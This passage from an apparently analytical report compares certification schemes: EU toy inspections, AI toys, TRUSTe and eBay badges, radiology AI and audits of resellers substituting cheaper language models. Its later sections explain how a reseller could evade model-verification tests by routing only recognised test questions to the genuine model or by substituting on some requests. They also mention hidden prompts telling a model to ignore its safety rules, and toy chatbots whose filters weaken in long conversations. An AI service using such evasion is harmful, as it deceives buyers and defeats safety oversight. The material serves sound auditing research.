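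The seller in the earlier example had 1,000 bad toys and a 5% chance of detection. If the seller posted each toy separately and customs checked parcels at random, there would be about a 6% chance that officials opened at least one. If they did, the seller would lose that toy but could still deliver the other 999. Real checks are not random, and officials who recognised a dangerous toy could look for more. But in most cases the main penalty is the loss of a cheap parcel.

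Customs ultimately refused 58,391 items in 2025. If just a tenth of all imported items broke the rules, a far lower rate than the inspections found, customs turned back about one bad item in 10,000. Checks inside the EU are also rare. Ashton reports that market surveillance authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, or about 46,000 products across the whole EU.

An authority that finds a dangerous toy still needs someone to hold responsible. For products from outside the EU, the law requires an "EU responsible person", a company or individual in the EU who confirms that the technical file and declaration exist and tells the authorities about known risks. In the toy test, 20 of the 70 toys had no responsible person's name or address on the product or packaging. For another 11, the name in the listing did not match the one that came with the toy. Some addresses appeared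 to be private homes. Eight responsible persons covered 38 of the toys, and all 38 had safety problems.

Marketplaces had to display these names but did not have to check that the address was real or that the person had an agreement with the seller. The European Parliament's *Protecting EU consumers against the practices of certain e-commerce platforms* (2025) points out that if the address is fake and the seller is abroad, nobody is liable and authorities cannot act against anyone. The penalty L in the earlier forgery rule is then close to zero, so better detection alone will not deter the seller.

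Sellers can also return under new names. The three suction-cup giraffes came from three platforms, and each had a different seller, manufacturer and responsible person. A marketplace had already removed a similar toy after the official alert. Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem of "cheap pseudonyms", but here the product reappears along with the seller.

In reviews of two toys that failed in both 2024 and 2025, buyers complained of what seemed to be the same problems that the laboratory found. One was an electrical activity board at risk of short circuits, and the other was a ball track whose balls could block a child's airway. Both toys stayed on sale despite the reviews, so bad reviews are unlikely to get an AI toy removed for storing recordings insecurely, which is harder for buyers to notice.

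### What platforms and customs have to do

EU law requires online marketplaces to identify their business sellers and to design listings so that sellers can give the required safety information. Marketplaces must also carry out random checks to stop removed products from returning. They have two days to take down a listing once they know that the product is dangerous or receive an official order. EU law does not generally make them liable for products that others sell on them.

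Platforms have improved most at the duties that don't depend on sellers. A 2026 check covered nearly 1,700 listings on 35 marketplaces, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026). The share of marketplaces registered with the EU's alert system was 91%, up from 53% a year earlier. Only 58% of the listings identified the product, the manufacturer and the responsible person. National authorities sent the marketplaces 560 orders about the rest. The check covered only the information in listings, so a dangerous product with a complete listing would have passed.

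In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products on its platform (Europe Direct, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The evidence included test purchases in which a "very high percentage" of chargers failed basic safety tests (The Brussels Times, *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys*). Unlike most of its sellers, Temu cannot avoid a fine by disappearing. Other measures have been less successful. Van Campenhout reports that in March a Paris appeal court rejected the French government's attempt to suspend Shein's marketplace.

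The EU also ended the customs duty exemption for parcels worth up to €150 on 1 July 2026, and importers now pay €3 per item. BEUC's *Safer online shopping thanks to EU Customs Reform* lists a further handling fee from 1 November and a shared customs database, due to open in July 2028. The fees may pay for more inspections and make bulk shipments more attractive, but they do not depend on whether a product is safe. The database could help officials recognise a seller or product they have stopped before, but Toy Industries of Europe's *EU Customs Reform* warns that it will not be fully operational until 2031.

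BEUC welcomes the reform for making platforms that import goods clearly responsible for the safety of those goods. But Ashton explains that the reform lets a marketplace choose whether to take on the importer's obligations, so one that declines may avoid that responsibility. BEUC's *Joint letter to EVP Stéphane Séjourné on the European Product Act* also stresses that customs clearance is not evidence that a product complies with safety rules.

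The September draft of a proposed European Product Act would go further by making marketplaces responsible for checking the products offered to EU consumers (Kroet, 2026, *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels*). Marketplaces would have to verify that each product had a digital record identifying its manufacturer (Tanti, 2026, *Online shopping shake-up*), and could become legally responsible for a product if they failed in their duties. The Commission planned to present the proposal on 6 October 2026.

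One form of this record is the digital product passport, which Ashton compares to an identity card for objects. The EU's new toy regulation will require one for every toy from August 2030. Passports should stop forgers who print a CE mark without any supporting documents, because customs computers can reject a toy that has no record. They will be less effective against sellers who enter false information, because the manufacturer fills in the passport, which makes it a self-declaration unless someone tests the toy.

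### Toys that contain a chatbot

Many AI toys come from the same kinds of little-known vendors as the toys in these inspections, but their most worrying faults are in what they say. In 2025, the Kumma bear, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, told PIRG testers where to find knives and how to light a match, and discussed sexual fetishes in detail. OpenAI cut off the toy maker's access to its models. By PIRG's 2026 tests, the bear had improved, but the GoLabs panda listed places to find knives, and longer conversations weakened the filters of both the panda and the Alilo bunny.

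The testers were adults who deliberately raised dangerous subjects with a small number of toys. Their results show that these toys could give dangerous answers, but not how often a child would hear one. Testing for small parts is easier because a badly designed rattle is dangerous in every copy, whereas a chatbot may answer the same question safely nine times and dangerously the tenth.

None of the usual marks on an AI toy certifies that its conversation is safe. In the EU, the toy standards behind the CE mark cover mechanical, chemical, fire and electrical hazards. Since August 2025, the radio equipment rules have also required internet-connected toys to protect networks and personal data. A CE mark on a recent AI toy is therefore supposed to cover data leaks like Bondu's, but it does not cover a toy telling a child where to find knives. The EU's AI Act extends the mark to high-risk AI systems,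 but having a chatbot does not automatically make a toy high-risk.

The United States requires toys to have a certificate based on tests by an approved laboratory, a stricter procedure than most CE marks involve. But those tests also concern physical and chemical hazards. kidSAFE's COPPA seal deals mainly with privacy, and even US senators had to ask which risky topics the assessor had tested with Curio's toy.

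Under the EU's new toy regulation, manufacturers must also consider risks to children's mental health. The CE mark could therefore cover AI toys' conversations with children from 2030. If no harmonised standard for conversation exists by then, makers of AI toys will probably need a notified body to assess their products, because they can declare conformity themselves only where standards cover all the relevant requirements.

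## Whether certified sellers turn out better than uncertified ones

The most direct test of a certificate is to compare the quality of certified and uncertified sellers. The European product inspections were not designed to do this, but researchers have done it for websites and eBay sellers, using data that ordinary buyers could not see.

Sellers choose whether to apply for certification, which can skew the comparison. Careful firms may apply more often than careless ones, which would make certified sellers look better even if the assessor improved no products. Bad firms may instead be the most eager to apply, since they have the most to gain. A parent choosing between two toys can ignore this problem, because the certificate is useful if certified toys are safer on average, whatever the reason. But a government that wants to make certification compulsory needs to know why they are safer.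 If the reason is only that careful firms apply more often, forcing careless firms to get certified may not make their products safer.

### A privacy seal on untrustworthy websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a US company that charged them up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it.

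Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically, and disclosed that he sat on its advisory board. The software entered a new email address into each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed every program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Other tests checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman analysed about half a million of the most visited sites. He also looked at a privacy seal from BBBOnLine, a programme of the Better Business Bureau (BBB).

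| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBB privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal appeared on 0.17% of good sites and 0.38% of bad ones, so a visitor who saw it should have trusted the site slightly less, though most certified sites were still trustworthy.

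Certified sites may have looked less trustworthy because they were more complex. A shop with forms and downloads can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than a simple page, and it may have more reason to buy a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with downloads or email sign-up forms. By his statistical measure, the link between the seal and untrustworthiness was about half as strong as in the raw data, but it was still unlikely to be due to chance.

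TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. The objection is reasonable, because TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer. MaxMoolah, a site on TRUSTe's list, promised "free" gifts, and its privacy policy allowed it to share email addresses. A test address given to the site received 485 emails a week. A site could apparently follow TRUSTe's rules and still do what its visitors feared. Cihon and colleagues call this means-ends decoupling. Edelman argues that users took the seal as a general sign of good business practice, so he judged sites by what users cared about.

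TRUSTe also disputed some of Edelman's examples. It said that two of the four bad sites he named had left the programme and that a third had never been certified but was on its customer list because of a database error. Edelman had used TRUSTe's member list to identify certified sites, so similar errors may have affected his count. Such errors could also mislead buyers who rely on an assessor's public register.

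### Why the BBB seal did better

The BBB seal cost up to $7,000 a year, almost as much as TRUSTe's, so the fee does not explain the difference. Good and bad sites pay the same fee, but Spence's condition requires a mark to be harder for bad sellers to get. The BBB came closer to meeting that condition because it checked applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local BBB chapter and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves.

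Three of the 287 sites with the BBB seal were untrustworthy, whereas about 16 would have been if they were as bad as TRUSTe's. The evidence that they were better than sites without a seal is weaker. Among 287 sites without a seal, about seven would be expected to be untrustworthy, and there would be three or fewer by chance about 7% of the time. Edelman writes that the BBB result also held among complex sites, but the figure in his table has the opposite sign, which may be a misprint.

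Strict checks also kept the privacy programme small. The BBB had a backlog of applications, had issued only 631 privacy certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants. Its Reliability seal programme, which involved less scrutiny, had about 50,000 members, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than members of the privacy programme.

TRUSTe's membership got worse as it grew. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The last figure is lower than the 5.4% in the table, presumably because the table covers only heavily visited sites.) Edelman had no data on sites' past behaviour, so he judged former members by their current behaviour. The trend therefore reflects which sites joined and left. It fits his theory that well-behaved early members gave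 the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could then exploit while users were slow to notice.

TRUSTe did little to remove such sites. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 had led it to require a member to change anything.

In November 2014, the FTC accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised between 2006 and January 2013, and of letting websites describe it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). That is less than $200 per missed review, a small sum for a company that could charge a single site thousands of dollars a year. The final order (FTC, 2015) prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting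 how it certifies companies. The case supports Edelman's view that TRUSTe checked its members too little, but it does not confirm his figures, because the FTC did not allege that the sites TRUSTe failed to review were bad ones.

### Baseball cards and free claims

TRUSTe charged for its seal, but most sellers of cheap AI products can call them safe for free. *Price, Quality and Reputation* (Jin and Kato, 2006) shows how much buyers will pay for similar claims about baseball cards. Jin and Kato bought cards on eBay and had a professional grader check them.

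A card's value depends heavily on its condition, which graders score from 1 to 10. Grading cost $6 to $20 at the time. The grader sealed the card in a plastic case with a serial number that anyone could look up on the grader's website. Sellers of ungraded cards could claim any condition, and buyers could not check the claim from a blurry photo.

Jin and Kato first watched 1,124 auctions of five well-known cards in 2001. Buyers paid 33% more for an ungraded card if the seller claimed it was a 9 than if the seller claimed a lower grade, and 51% more if the seller claimed it was a 10.

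Sellers' claims that their ungraded cards were 10s were hardly believable. In May 2001, a Ken Griffey Jr. card graded 10 sold for an average of $1,450, while ungraded copies that sellers described as a 10 sold for about $94. A seller who thought the card had even an 8% chance of getting a 10 would have done better to pay for grading, even if a lower grade made the card worthless. When an honest test is this cheap, buyers should treat a missing certificate as a bad sign, as Grossman and Milgrom argued.

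Jin and Kato then paid for 107 ungraded cards, about half from sellers with the highest claims that week and half from sellers with modest claims or none. The genuine cards from the two groups had almost the same average grade, 7.30 for high claims and 7.37 for the others. But four cards never arrived and seven were counterfeit. Nine of these 11 frauds came from sellers with high claims, even though buyers were paying extra for those sellers' cards. If each fraud counts as a grade of zero, the averages were 6.06 for high claims and 7.05 for the others.

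Sellers with better eBay ratings were less likely to cheat, though their genuine cards were no better. Ratings were also easy to manipulate. One seller completed seven sales honestly and waited more than three weeks, until eBay no longer showed what those sales had been. The seller then defrauded buyers in 25 of the next 27 auctions, all within a week, and abandoned the account. Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem of cheap pseudonyms.

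The study covered only a few cards and measured quality by the professional grade, so it could not test whether the graders were accurate. But it shows that buyers may pay for an unverified claim even when a cheap, checkable certificate is available. More experienced buyers tended to choose graded cards, and Jin and Kato think the high claims misled the inexperienced ones.

### Badges that eBay awards itself

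In 2009, eBay introduced a "Top Rated Seller" badge. A seller in the UK needed at least 100 sales or £2,000 in revenue in the past year, 98% positive feedback and high average ratings. No more than 0.5% of its transactions could have very low ratings, although two were always allowed. Buyers could see a seller's average ratings but not how many very low ones it had. The averages were only weakly related to whether a seller had the badge, so the badge gave buyers information they could not easily work out themselves.

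Elfenbein and colleagues measured the badge's effect on sales by comparing listings of the same item by the same seller at the same price, with and without it. Their data included 16.3 million listings from almost 23,000 sellers. The badge raised the chance of a sale by 7%, which was worth about £0.89 on an item priced at £14. The effect was about 50% larger in product categories where few sellers had the badge than in those where many did. When more sellers in a category gained the badge, other sellers in that category sold less, especially those that already had the badge.

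Comparing a seller with itself removes the problem that better sellers may seek certification. It also means this result concerns buyers' trust in the badge, not whether they were right to trust it. *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence on quality from eBay's US site, where the new badge replaced "Powerseller", a badge that was easier to earn.

The new rules included a limit on disputes with buyers, which only eBay could see. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to 4%. Some of the roughly 400 product categories lost fewer than a tenth of their badged sellers, and others lost as many as half. The researchers could therefore compare heavily affected categories with less affected ones.

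The typical seller's public feedback was 100% positive, so Hui and colleagues measured quality by dividing positive reviews by all sales. Buyers who left no review therefore lowered a seller's score. Sellers who kept the badge under the stricter rules had scored higher on this measure than those who lost it.

### What happened when eBay raised the bar

A stricter badge can raise prices for both the best and the worst sellers. Suppose a market has equal numbers of good, middling and bad sellers, whose goods are worth 100, 60 and 20, and buyers pay the average value of what they think they are getting. The table shows the prices if the badge covers good and middling sellers, and if it covers only good ones.

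| Seller | Price with an easy badge | Price with a strict badge |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 80 | 100 |
| Middling | 80 | 40 |
| Bad | 20 | 40 |

Good sellers gain because they no longer share the badge with middling ones, and bad sellers gain because buyers think better of sellers without a badge now that middling sellers are among them.

Prices on eBay moved in these directions, but by much less. Within three months, they rose by about 5% for sellers who kept the badge and 3% for those who had never had one, and fell by less than 1% for those who lost it.

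More sellers entered the categories that lost the most badges, but this effect faded after six months. The average quality of new entrants also rose and stayed higher for at least a year. Most entrants were existing eBay sellers moving into a new category, so the results may not apply to completely new businesses. Among established sellers, those who lost the badge and regained it within three months improved fastest. Certification therefore changed both who entered the market and how hard some sellers tried.

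In the American Economic Association's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), Hui says that stricter certification requirements also attract more sellers of very low quality. The evidence for this is weaker, because in a 2019 draft of the study, the best new entrants were clearly better than before, but the change among the worst was too small to distinguish from chance. Hui and colleagues roughly estimate that buyers gained 2% overall. eBay changed its search rankings at the same time, although the researchers tried to account for this.

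### Why eBay could do what TRUSTe did not

eBay handles every sale, so it knows how many customers complained about a seller. TRUSTe mostly had to rely on what websites told it and on complaints from users. eBay also reassessed every seller monthly and removed the badge automatically from those who no longer qualified, whereas TRUSTe almost never revoked a seal.

TRUSTe and eBay also had different incentives. TRUSTe earned a fee only for the sites it certified. eBay gave badged sellers a discount of up to 20% on its commission, so it had less reason to award badges too easily. It also earned money from future sales, which bad sellers could put at risk.

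The badge made the card seller's trick harder, because a new account needed a substantial sales record to qualify. But a seller who started cheating just after a monthly assessment could keep the badge until the next one.

A company that runs an AI model for toy makers is in a similar position to eBay. The toys' requests pass through its servers, and it can cut off a customer, as OpenAI did with the maker of the Kumma bear. But OpenAI acted after PIRG had published its tests, so a company that can observe a product's behaviour may not be monitoring it.

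eBay's badge also concerns things that buyers notice, such as late or missing parcels. A badge based on complaints would miss insecure data storage and other faults that buyers cannot see.

Even complaints about visible faults can be unfair to a seller, since the postal service may be to blame for a late parcel. In 2016, eBay removed most customer reports from its criteria and added direct measures of what sellers did, according to Hui, Jin and Liu in *Designing Quality Certificates*. They say customer reports are closer to what buyers care about, but sellers may make less effort if their badge depends on luck. Luck also largely determines whether an AI toy's maker receives a complaint if the toy gives dangerous answers only rarely. An assessor, however, can check directly whether the maker tests each software update.

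### AI products for radiology

The closest thing to a large comparison for AI is research on software that helps radiologists read medical scans. These products need a CE mark for clinical use in the EU, and manufacturers must have clinical evidence to get one. The evidence they submit is not public, so researchers have counted how many products have support in peer-reviewed journals.

Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of 100 CE-marked products. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that the share with at least one peer-reviewed paper had risen to 66% of the 173 products on the market in March 2023. Among the 85 products that appeared in both studies, the share rose from 39% to 81%. These figures imply that only about half of the newer products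 had published evidence, so the evidence for many products seems to be published only after they get the mark.

A published paper does not necessarily show that a product helps patients. Only 31% of the products had evidence on anything beyond technical performance and accuracy, such as whether radiologists made better diagnoses with the software. Just 45% of the newer studies were independent of the vendor.

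The most recent count, *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026), covers a smaller group of 16 CE-marked products for finding and assessing lung nodules that were on the market in January 2025. It found no peer-reviewed evidence for six of them. The other ten had 60 studies, four of which tested the software prospectively. None of the 60 measured patients' outcomes.

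Products with the same mark can also perform differently. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI* describes an independent test in which four of seven products for detecting lung nodules on X-rays did better than human readers. A hospital could not have identified those four by the mark.

None of these studies has an uncertified comparison group, because a product without the CE mark cannot normally be sold for clinical use. The counts therefore can't show whether CE-marked software is better than what hospitals would buy if the mark did not exist. A lack of published papers doesn't prove that a product is bad either, since the manufacturer may have given the assessor good evidence without publishing it.

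Researchers could instead compare products certified under different rules, as Hui and colleagues did with eBay's old and new badges. The EU has replaced its medical device directive with a stricter regulation. Of the 16 lung products, ten have certificates under the regulation and six under the directive, but with groups this small, researchers could detect only a very large difference in quality.

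The stricter rules may also have kept products off the market. The number of new CE-marked radiology products fell from 44 in 2020 to 24 in 2021 and four in 2022, which Antonissen and colleagues attribute partly to the new regulation and partly to a saturated market. A seller who lost eBay's badge could keep selling at a lower price, but a medical AI company that cannot get a CE mark cannot sell in the EU's clinical market.

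## Tests of AI services sold under a well-known model's name

A company that buys access to a language model over the internet may not know which model it is getting, whereas a hospital that installs CE-marked radiology software knows which product it has. The company's software sends a question and the name of a model to a server, which returns text. If a cheaper model wrote the text, which researchers call model substitution, the reply may not reveal it, and the named model's certificates do not apply.

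### Why people buy from unofficial resellers

Developers such as OpenAI and Google sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Many people cannot use the official APIs. Customers in China, Russia and Iran cannot connect directly to OpenAI's, and others cannot pay by the accepted methods or afford the price. Unofficial resellers offer the same model names at a lower price and without regional limits. *Real Money, Fake Models* calls these services shadow APIs. They sell access through their own accounts and do not disclose where they send customers' requests. The term does not cover authorised channels such as Microsoft's Azure, or marketplaces such as OpenRouter that publish their routes.

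The researchers looked for shadow APIs in the code behind 2,113 papers from two AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects that used a language model through an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub, a site for sharing code, for other projects that contained the shadow APIs' addresses, and repeated the search until they found no new services. In total, they found 17 services and 187 papers that had used them, including 116 accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. The customers were AI researchers, who are better able than most buyers to check what they are getting.

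The sellers have little to lose if someone catches them substituting one model for another. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing. Substitution also takes little work for the 11 services that ran on free software that puts many developers' models behind one address and routes requests among them.

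### An audit of three resellers

The researchers audited three of the 17 services between September and December 2025. They chose popular ones that were open to the public and offered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They tested eight models on each, which made 24 combinations of service and model.

The researchers used a fingerprint test called LLMmap to identify the models. The test sends a service a few questions that different models tend to answer differently, converts the answers into numbers and measures how far these are from the numbers for known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the closest known model was not the advertised one. In three more (12.5%), the match was correct, but the distance was more than 25% greater than for the official API.

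| What the answers most resembled | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A small open model from another developer | 4 | "GPT-5" resembled GLM-4-9B |
| A version without step-by-step reasoning | 2 | "DeepSeek-Reasoner" resembled DeepSeek-Chat |
| Another model or version from the same developer | 5 | "GPT-4o-mini" resembled GPT-4o |

The six cases in the first two rows look like cost-cutting. The other five are harder to explain that way, since GPT-4o is more expensive than GPT-4o-mini.

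The researchers also ran the test on services they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutes. With a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest services would produce less than one false alarm on average, so chance does not explain 11 failures. But the test can only identify the closest model on its list, which may not be the model the service used.

The largest loss of quality occurred where the fingerprint matched the advertised model. On questions from US medical licensing exams, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through all three resellers, a gap of up to 47.21 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the resellers used the genuine model but disabled or reduced its reasoning to save money. The three services agreed with the official answers almost equally often, between 49.57% and 49.65% of the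 time. A shared supplier or default setting could explain this similarity, but the accuracy figures alone cannot establish the cause.

The "GPT-5" sold by two services had a fingerprint resembling GLM-4-9B's, but it scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 in a mathematics competition. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should score far lower. This mismatch is the most striking in the audit but also one of the least certain, because either the fingerprint was wrong or the services sent the mathematics questions to a better model.

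A buyer who tries out a service may not notice a substitute. For example, one service sold as "GPT-4o-mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers tested the real Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 42.9% on graduate-level science questions, close to GPT-4o-mini's 44.6%. It fell well behind only in competition mathematics, where it scored 3.3% against 14.4%.

The resellers' versions gave more harmful replies than the official models in some tests and less harmful replies in others. The researchers disguised harmful requests and scored the replies for harmfulness from 0 to 1. When they scrambled the letters, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on one set of requests, and the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. With another disguise, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.05 and the official model scored 0.01. The lower scores do not necessarily mean that the resellers' versions were safer, because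 a weaker model may fail to unscramble the request. In either case, a safety test of the official model did not show how the resellers' versions behaved.

The researchers found no link between a service's price and its loss of accuracy, although with 24 cases they could have detected only a strong one. One service charged the full official price for the "GPT-5" that resembled GLM-4-9B. Only four of the 24 combinations passed all the checks of identity, answers, accuracy and response times, and three of those four came from the same service.

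These rates apply only to the three audited services in late 2025. The researchers found all 17 services through academic code, so they may have missed services that other customers use. The 14 they did not audit may be better or worse. A mismatch also does not prove that the reseller meant to deceive anyone, since its supplier may have deceived it.

Some sellers in the wider market now display "model verification passed" badges on their price pages. The researchers call these claims unverifiable. Some websites now also test services on buyers' behalf.

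### Genuine sign-ins on doubtful shops

A seller can also use a genuine sign of trust that is unrelated to its product, such as a Google sign-in. Markovic (2026) reported in *Scammers use genuine Google sign-ins to sell costly, unverified AI subscriptions* that the security company Malwarebytes had found more than 100 websites selling such subscriptions. Some used the names of existing products, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while others used brands with no public history. Prices ranged from under $10 a month to more than $2,000 a year.

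The sites sent visitors to a real Google sign-in page, which asked for their name, email address and profile picture. The sites then directed visitors to paid plans. A real sign-in page shows only that Google handled the login. Like the test reports that Toy Industries of Europe found in one listing, which were for a different toy, it is not evidence about the product being sold.

The Google page gave a useful clue by showing a contact address for the site's developer. On several sites, this was a free webmail address unconnected with the brand. To see it, a visitor would have to read the small print on a page that most people click through.

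All the sites used a $249 website kit, with extra templates at about $2 each. One $2,000 annual subscription would cover the cost of eight kits. One site still had the word "boilerplate" in the name of a paid plan. Shared files and similar developer addresses suggest that one person or a small group ran the whole network. Malwarebytes did not establish which AI models, if any, the subscriptions provided.

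### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Regular checks of a service could show whether the model answering users is the one that was certified. Several groups have developed statistical tests for this. The tester needs a reference copy of the model, either run on the tester's own computer or accessed through the developer's official API. The tester asks the service and the reference copy the same questions and compares the answers.

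Language models choose their words partly at random, so even two sets of answers from the same model differ. The tester therefore calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If the result is below 5%, the tester flags the service, so an honest service will fail about one check in 20.

An early test, *Model Equality Testing* (2024), compares the text of the answers position by position. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Newer tests need fewer answers or look at different behaviour.

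In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 100 ordinary questions to the service once each and to the reference copy 100 times each. They score every answer by how unlikely its words are under the reference model, then rank the service's answer to each question among the 100 reference answers. If the service uses the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly, with about ten of the 100 in each tenth of the range. A substitute model's ranks tend to bunch in one part of the range.

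The rank test often misses compressed models, which store their numbers less precisely and cost less to run. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that the compressed version answered, from none to all. On average, they detected heavily compressed ("4-bit") versions 39% to 64% of the time. For two of the three models, they detected lightly compressed ("8-bit") versions only about 5% of the time, no better than chance. Light compression may not affect quality much, but the assessor will have tested only the original model.

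Wang and colleagues test what a model does instead of what it writes. They give it a task and several equivalent tools, such as three different email services, and record which one it chooses. Models have stable preferences, which come from their training. The test uses 20 such situations and repeats each 50 times.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test a service by asking it to pick an arbitrary item, such as a letter, number or colour. Models are bad at picking randomly, and each favours different answers. The service's answers can be compared with those from the official API, so the test also works for closed models, whose files only the developer has.

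*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm, presents a test designed for services that use a substitute model only some of the time. The table compares the four newer tests.

| Test | Requests and cost per check | False alarms | Substitutes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 requests, plus 10,000 answers from a local copy | 6% to 9% for the same model on a different chip | All 630 pairs of different models, when Wang and colleagues ran the test |
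| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 requests, under $1 | None in 36 checks | All 630 pairs |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 requests, $0.003 to $0.048, plus up to $0.96 once for the reference | Under 8% | More than 99% for four advertised models |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 requests, under $0.16, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics chip | At most 6.9% on any of 26 real services | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with a tenth of requests substituted |

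The rows are not directly comparable, because each group tested different models and Mei and colleagues attempted a harder task. But the costs are low in every case. At Miao and colleagues' prices, a public body could check 1,000 services every day for less than $50 a day, so unlike customs officials, it could realistically check everything on sale.

Frequent checks make false alarms a problem. If an honest service has a 5% chance of failing each daily check, it has a 79% chance of failing at least once in 30 days. Repeating every failed check, and flagging only services that fail twice, would reduce the chance of a false alarm over the same period to about 7%. This works only if the false alarms are due to chance, because a service with unusual settings would fail the second check for the same reason as the first.

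### Substitutes that answer only some requests

A seller who replaces the model for every request is fairly easy to catch, but replacing it for only a tenth of requests makes detection much harder. Nine in ten answers are then genuine, so the average difference from the reference copy is a tenth as large. A test that compares averages needs about 100 times as many answers to detect this smaller difference, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

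Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from large Llama models with answers from compressed versions of them. When the compressed versions supplied a fifth of the answers, the method from *Model Equality Testing* flagged the mixture only about 5% of the time, as often as it would flag a service using only the genuine model. Wang and colleagues tried passing off GPT-4o-mini as GPT-4o. Their test detected the substitution when the real GPT-4o answered 40% of requests, but not when it answered 50%. For a newer pair of OpenAI models, the test missed the substitution once the real model answered 40% of requests.

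Even an imperfect test limits how much a seller can gain by substituting a cheaper model. A seller who has to use the genuine model for half of all requests to pass the test saves only half as much as one who never uses it. But a buyer concerned about safety still gets half of their answers from a model that nobody certified.

Mei and colleagues reduce the problem by looking for individual unusual answers. An honest change of settings tends to shift all of a service's answers a little, whereas using a different model for some requests adds a few answers that would be very unusual for the advertised model. The test first corrects for the general shift and then counts the unusual answers that remain. It flags a service if the count among 200 answers exceeds a threshold, which ranges from five to eight depending on the advertised model and the type of request.

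The test worked well for most substitutes but failed for the previous release of the advertised model when the developer's own platform supplied it and the answers were long. It caught that substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the older model answered a quarter of all requests, and using 400 requests instead of 200 did not help. The test also requires the advertised model's files, so outsiders cannot use it for closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.

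A seller may also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Collecting more answers to the same questions would not expose this. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to copy a larger one's tool choices in 48 test situations. The small model passed on those 48 but failed on 12 new ones, so they recommend keeping some questions private and replacing them often. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a seller could easily recognise their test, which has only five questions. Two other tests, one by Zhu and colleagues and one by Mei and colleagues, include questions from real chatbot conversations, which look more like normal traffic. But Zhu and colleagues did not try their test against a seller who knew exactly how it worked.

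### Honest services that look dishonest

A service can use the genuine model and still give different answers from the reference copy. Many services add a system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before the customer's question. They may also change how random the model's answers are or make it less likely to repeat words. Customers usually cannot see these settings.

Wang and colleagues added three harmless system prompts to five models, making 15 cases in which any alarm was false. *Model Equality Testing* raised ten false alarms, Zhu and colleagues' test eight, and Wang and colleagues' own test one. A prompt of a single space triggered *Model Equality Testing* on three of the five models. These rates are rough because there were only 15 cases, but the problem also affects real services. When the same three tests were run on nine services sold through OpenRouter, *Model Equality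 Testing* flagged eight, Zhu and colleagues' test seven, and Wang and colleagues' test two, but nobody outside the services knows which verdicts were right.

Other honest choices cause similar errors. Zhu and colleagues traced one service's failures on the test from *Model Equality Testing* to a missing space at the start of each answer. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, a genuine DeepSeek model failed at least 99% of checks when it was instructed to answer in lower case. Mei and colleagues found that their test would have flagged a developer's own service in 27% of checks if they had not allowed for settings that discourage repetition.

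A test that tolerates all such changes could miss a hidden instruction that tells the model to ignore its safety rules, which a buyer would want to know about. Zhu and colleagues' test detected instructions of this kind 86% to 90% of the time, averaged over all possible shares of affected requests. Wang and colleagues did not try their test on such instructions, and it might miss them because they may not change which email tool the model chooses.

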